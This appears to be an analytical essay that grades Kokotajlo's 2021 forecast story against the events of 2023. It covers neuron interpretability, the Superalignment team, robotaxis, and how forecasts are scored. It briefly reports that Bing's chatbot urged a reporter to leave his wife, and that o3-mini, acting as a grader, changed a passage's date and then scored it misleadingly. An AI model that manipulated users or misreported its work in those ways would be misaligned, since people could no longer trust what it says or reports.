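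Even those explanations were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them. The neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, did not activate on one mention of Thursday. The scoring method can easily overlook such errors. The explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" can get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to "2000", because the handful of passages used for scoring will rarely include "2001". Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations while the model was completing sentences, and found no evidence that the neurons controlled the concepts in their descriptions.

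The content of this project almost exactly matches what Kokotajlo described, but it is less clear that the project was big or belonged to "the community". Huang and colleagues called it the largest effort of its kind at the time, and a reader in the LessWrong discussion *New OpenAI Paper* called it a "large-scale undertaking aimed at alignment". But Bills and colleagues were ten people at one company. They thanked several well-known safety researchers elsewhere, including Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, for discussions or feedback, but that is much less involvement than a joint project would have. Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI by then, though the study's credits don't mention him.

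OpenAI's next programme was certainly big. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published that July, announced a new team that would try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The company gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Part of the plan was to use automated interpretability to find problems inside a model.

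The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who said the team never came close to receiving the promised share. Fortune (2024) reported that Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who co-wrote the neuron study, had also left the company by that August.

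The prediction was mostly right. The neuron study matches the prediction's subject, and Superalignment matches its scale. Both belonged to a company rather than to the community at large, but many of the people involved came from that community, and Kokotajlo did not say who would pay. Work on the idea also continued elsewhere. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a later system co-led by an MIT researcher, in which a model proposes an explanation for a neuron, designs an experiment to test it, and revises the explanation.

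### Did AI-safety researchers expect a point of no return by 2030?

No survey from 2023 appears to have asked AI-safety researchers or LessWrong readers when they expected a point of no return, so nobody can check whether "almost half" of them put it before 2030. Questions about when human-level AI will arrive are not a substitute, because a point of no return could come earlier, for instance if a company or government became too committed to a dangerous course to turn back, or it might never come.

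The evidence for the direction of the change is better, though it comes from individuals. In his later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, written after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said his timelines had shortened somewhat, mostly because of public information rather than anything he had seen inside OpenAI. Sutskever and Leike wrote in OpenAI's announcement that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", but "could" is compatible with a probability far below 50%.

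People certainly had the "uncanny experience" of talking to chatbots, which Kokotajlo gave as one cause of the shift in opinion. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It is not known how much such conversations changed the minds of people who already studied AI risk.

### Self-driving cars and delivery drones

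The outlook for self-driving cars improved and then worsened in 2023. On 10 August California's regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In early October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. Kokotajlo's claim that self-driving cars "don't seem to be happening anytime soon" would have looked doubtful in August and fairly good in November. Even then it was too pessimistic about Waymo, which kept operating and had offered driverless rides to the public near Phoenix since 2020.

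He was closer to the truth about drones. CNBC reported in May 2023 that Amazon's drones had made only about 100 deliveries, against a target of 10,000 for the year. Drone delivery did exist where it met a harder need than convenience. Zipline, for example, had been flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016.

Kokotajlo also predicted that most people would blame the AI methods of the day. In November 2023, Mialon and colleagues wrote that most systems based on neural networks can fail unpredictably in common situations, and that this was holding back self-driving cars. This is the kind of explanation he predicted, though one remark in a paper about chatbots doesn't establish what most people thought.

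In his story, the dispute over those methods stays unsettled because nobody can afford much larger networks or tolerate many more crashes. Robotaxis have since become an ordinary service in several American cities. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. It is now hard to argue that systems built around neural networks can't handle real streets.

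That doesn't prove the "true believers" right, because Waymo did not simply enlarge the networks of 2021. Its cars also rely on laser sensors, detailed maps and remote staff who can advise a car in difficult situations. Waymo has also driven billions of miles in simulation, where crashes are harmless, so it found a practical version of an option that Kokotajlo's story treats as impractical. Tesla's system is a better test of the true believers' view, since it depends mainly on cameras and a large network trained on driving footage. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin only in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

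## How have the 2023 predictions been graded, and what do the grades show?

Most assessments of Kokotajlo's story cover all five years in a sentence or two. The main exception is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which Jonny Spicer posted on LessWrong in February 2025. He scored each prediction in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 sections separately.

### Spicer's scores

Spicer picked out anything he could reasonably call a meaningful prediction, whether or not it contained a number. For example, the line "The hype is building" simply became "In 2022, the hype is building". He then gave each prediction two scores, on scales that the research group Arb had used to grade famous futurists:

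- *Correctness* is 0 for clearly wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for clearly right.
- *Difficulty* is 1 for something already generally known at the time, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculative but on trend, 4 for above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 for prescient, with no trend to go on.

Multiplying the two gives what Arb calls "smartness", which runs from 0 to 10.

For 2023, Spicer counted ten predictions and judged five right, four ambiguous or partly right, and one wrong. Scoring these grades as 2, 1 and 0 points gives an average of 1.4 out of 2. The same calculation gives 1.67 for 2022 and 1.13 for 2024. He had expected accuracy to fall from year to year. That is a reasonable expectation, because each year of the story builds on the one before.

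The middle score covers both claims that came close and claims that nobody can check. For example, nobody can check the prediction that almost half of AI-safety researchers would expect a point of no return by 2030, because nobody surveyed them about it. The average for 2023 would range from 1.0 if all four ambiguous claims were wrong to 1.8 if all four were right.

Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring, less than two minutes per prediction, and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. That is probably enough to judge whether there was a lot of hype in 2023, but not what GPT-4 cost to train, because outside estimates differ widely. He showed his first scores to the forecaster Eli Lifland and changed several afterwards, but Lifland did not review every prediction carefully and does not endorse every score. Lifland was also not a disinterested reviewer, because he and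 Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* together less than two months later.

The table of results also contains an arithmetic error. Over the three years, the columns add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous and 7 wrong, or 35 in all. The totals row lists 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, but gives the total as 35. Elsewhere in the post, Spicer says he recorded 33 predictions and mentions two more, both about 2022, that he missed and an AI model found. Perhaps he added those two to the 2022 row and forgot to update the column totals. (A commenter noticed the mistake but wrongly gave the correct total as 37.) The three-year average doesn't match the yearly counts either, since they give 47 points for 35 predictions, or 1.34, and he reported 1.43. The row for 2023 adds up correctly and isn't affected by these errors.

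### One sentence or four predictions?

Kokotajlo's first sentence about 2023 covers the size of the largest models, the cost of training them, the time training takes and the share of the world's chips it uses. Spicer quotes the whole sentence as an example of a prediction he recorded, which suggests he scored it as one item. But he also faults the AI model he tested for merging size, cost and duration into a single prediction.

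The choice makes a difference. On the evidence about GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the size and the cost were near misses, worth 1 point each, and the duration and the share of chips were wrong. Suppose that Spicer scored the whole sentence as one of his four ambiguous claims. The other nine then earned 13 points between them, and the average for 2023 depends on how one counts the tenth:

| How the sentence counts | Its points | Average for 2023 |
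|---|---|---|
| One claim, a near miss | 1 out of 2 | 14/10 = 1.40 |
| One claim, wrong unless every part is right | 0 out of 2 | 13/10 = 1.30 |
| Four separate claims | 2 out of 8 | 15/13 = 1.15 |

Splitting can also raise the average. The passage on hype makes at least four claims, all more or less right: the hype is extreme, people argue about common sense, critics write bitter essays, and people think assistants are close. If Spicer counted the passage as one correct prediction, dividing it into four would add 6 points and three claims, making the average 20/13, or 1.54. So two graders could agree on every fact and still give the same five paragraphs different averages, 1.15 and 1.54.

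A sensible rule is to grade two claims separately if either could come true without the other. A training run could have cost $300 million and taken only three months, so cost and duration should count separately. But under this rule, the sentence on model size counts four times as much as the one on revenue, even though the revenue prediction was arguably more important.

### Would a second grader agree?

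Spicer also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model released in January 2025, extract and score the predictions. His script cut the story into short chunks and asked the model to list the predictions in each. It then showed the model its first list and asked it to add any it had missed. The model produced 29 predictions, and Spicer accepted 23. In one of those he rejected, the model had changed the date of a passage about Taiwan from 2024 to 2030, and it then graded the prediction as though 2030 had already happened.

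He used only the scores for 2022 and 2023, because o3-mini's training data ended in October 2023. On average, the model's correctness scores differed from his by 0.75, on a scale only two points wide, and its difficulty scores by 0.83.

A gap of 0.75 is large. By Spicer's counts for those two years (12 right, 5 ambiguous, 2 wrong), giving every prediction a 1 without reading it would have produced a gap of about 0.74, and giving every prediction a 2 would have produced a gap of only 0.47. But o3-mini had no web search and could not have known how 2023 ended. Spicer found its explanations generally convincing and thought it was often only missing some piece of information. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how far two well-informed people would disagree.

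Spicer listed the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 among those that seemed furthest off, but a commenter disagreed, calling it "completely on the money".

A harsher critic, a pseudonymous forum user called scruiser, said Spicer had scored the story "very very generously" in a thread mocking *AI 2027*, titled *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn*. Of the seven passages scruiser went through, only the claim about revenue belongs to 2023. Spicer had named that claim as one of the three most impressive in the first three years, but scruiser laughed at it, arguing that AI companies "are still losing money per customer" and so can't have recouped anything.

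Spicer and scruiser were grading different claims. Kokotajlo wrote only that revenue would recoup training costs, which OpenAI's did, while scruiser was judging the losses of the company as a whole (though these don't show a loss on each customer). Spicer is right about the wording, but scruiser has a point about the impression it gives, since many readers would take the claim to describe a profitable business.

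### Kokotajlo on his own record

Kokotajlo first reassessed his story soon after ChatGPT came out, in a review posted under *What 2026 looks like*. A month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about building the story around chatbots, but the public's reaction to ChatGPT persuaded him that things were "basically on trend". A reader objected that, contrary to the story's 2022 section, GPT-3 was not yet obsolete. Kokotajlo replied that there was hardly any reason to still use the original version, but conceded that the story had been somewhat too optimistic on this point. The review can't count as a grade for the 2023 predictions because the year had barely begun, if it had begun at all.

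By the 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo was more confident. He said reality had been closer to the story than even he expected, though he attributed the accuracy of the exact years partly to luck. He said little about 2023. He mentioned the revenue prediction and the growth in model size, but not the year-long training run or the share of Nvidia's chips.

When Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world, Kokotajlo replied that he had predicted no self-driving cars. That is a fair answer to the charge of overestimating progress, but Waymo had robotaxis in several cities by then, so his prediction had underestimated it.

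Kokotajlo also admitted that his predictions about new chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly. The 2023 section's prediction about "a significant fraction" of chip output has the same problem because he never named a threshold, though an estimate of 2 per cent seems to refute it.

### Did he get it all right?

The most enthusiastic verdict comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (April 2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right." Alexander took this back in the next line and listed some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024 as predicted; AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025; and the expected wave of AI propaganda never came. None of these exceptions concerns 2023, and the list omits the year-long training run, which Kokotajlo also got wrong. Alexander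 had helped write *AI 2027* and was introducing it to the public, so he had a reason to present Kokotajlo's record favourably.

Alexander also made the story sound harder to write than it was. He said it was written two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was fifteen months. He also wrote that nobody except researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI, although Kokotajlo's edit to the post reports ten million active chatbot users in China in 2021. Alexander's other description of the story, a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", is much more accurate.

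A blog post from the same month, *On AI 2027* (2025), calls the 2021 predictions prescient but finds many of them slightly off in timing or detail. Its author worries that such small errors could add up in a forecast of human-level AI as early as 2027. For example, Kokotajlo's figure for the cost of training in 2023 was too high by a factor of two or more, and final training runs reached it roughly two years late. A grader can reasonably call that a near miss, but a two-year delay in human-level AI, the central event of *AI 2027*, would matter much more.

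Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is a finance term for an edge over other investors), goes through the story claim by claim and draws a different distinction, finding that the technical forecasts held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo suggests this is because AI capabilities have followed steady trends that a forecaster can extend, while politics has no such trends. Spicer had a similar impression from skimming his own scores. Nardo links to Spicer's post and to the interview with Collier, so this assessment is not wholly independent.

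The section on 2023 shows, if anything, the reverse of this pattern. Its statements about the size, cost and duration of training and the chips it used were near misses or wrong, while those about people and money (the hype, the bitter essays, the investment, the revenue) were mostly right. Some technical predictions also held up, such as the one that going much bigger would be hard. Nardo counts the revenue claim as technical too, but revenue depends on customers at least as much as on technology. Nardo also softens the training cost to "$100M+".

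The 2023 section also makes no political predictions. The political predictions that failed, about propaganda, censorship and an internet split along ideological lines, are in the sections on 2024 and 2026. Five of the seven predictions that Spicer marked wrong are for 2024. The evidence for Nardo's pattern therefore comes from years other than 2023, though the pattern may well hold for the story as a whole.

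### How hard were the predictions to make?

A correct prediction deserves less credit if informed people already expected the same thing. Thane Ruthenis (2025) raised this point in a LessWrong comment. Kokotajlo's story looked surprisingly prescient to Ruthenis, while *AI 2027* seemed to contain nothing surprising. Ruthenis suggested that this might only be because he had barely known how the technology worked in 2021 and had since learned a great deal. He asked whether there was a small, very well-informed group in 2021 who would have found the story a "somewhat-boring default prediction".

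Kokotajlo answered that there was, more or less. People he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him that the story was helpful and seemed about right. He guessed that two-thirds of the difference Ruthenis felt came from having learned more since 2021, and the other third from *AI 2027* being more cautious, after several authors and many reviewers had trimmed the odder ideas.

This is weak evidence, since he was recalling, almost four years later, what acquaintances had said about the story as a whole, and they may not have agreed with every number in it. But the difficulty scores suggest something similar. Spicer reports an average smartness of 3.37 and an average correctness of 1.43. Dividing the first by the second gives the predictions' average difficulty, weighted by the points each earned. The result is about 2.4, between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend".

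Arb graded the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov on the same scales, and his figures were 2.50 and 0.82, which gives about 3.0. Kokotajlo was right much more often than Asimov, but on easier claims. Asimov was also looking 36 years ahead on average, so Spicer himself calls the comparison somewhat unfair. Kokotajlo's averages cover 2022 to 2024, so his figure for 2023 alone could be higher or lower.

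Another way to judge how hard the predictions were is to imagine someone in 2021 who assumed that nothing would change. This person would have said that self-driving cars and delivery drones were still some way off, general-purpose AI assistants didn't work reliably, and critics were writing scornful essays about language models. These claims were about as true in 2023 as in 2021, and each gets 2 points on the correctness scale, the same as a correct prediction of a surprising change. But this person would have missed the explosion of hype, the rush of investment, revenue large enough to pay for GPT-4's training, and the project to automate interpretability. Kokotajlo deserves most of his credit for 2023 for predicting these.

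The grades measure whether a prediction came true, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. The revenue claim gets full marks for correctness and, according to Spicer, unusually high marks for difficulty, but Kokotajlo reached it partly from an inflated estimate of what GPT-3 was earning.

Ruthenis also asked whether Kokotajlo's advantage lay in making unusually good predictions or in watching the right things when nobody else was, and then extrapolating in a fairly basic way. Kokotajlo replied that the second is the best way of doing the first, and asked, "How else would you do it?" This seems right. Many people could have extended the same trend lines in 2021, but few wrote down what a world with the resulting models would look like. But this advantage shrinks once many people are watching the same trends, so it gives less reason to trust his later forecasts than to admire the earlier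 one.

When Collier asked how much the record should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that *AI 2027* has to get more technological transitions right than the earlier story did, including AI that speeds up its own development. There is no comparable trend to extend for that transition.

There is also a selection effect, since people still read and grade this story largely because it turned out well. The workshop where Kokotajlo began it invited every participant to write a future history. If twenty people each write one, the best will look impressive even if all of them are only moderately good at forecasting. Spicer suggested grading other forecasters on the same scales, which would help separate skill from luck if somebody chose the forecasters before finding out how well they had done.
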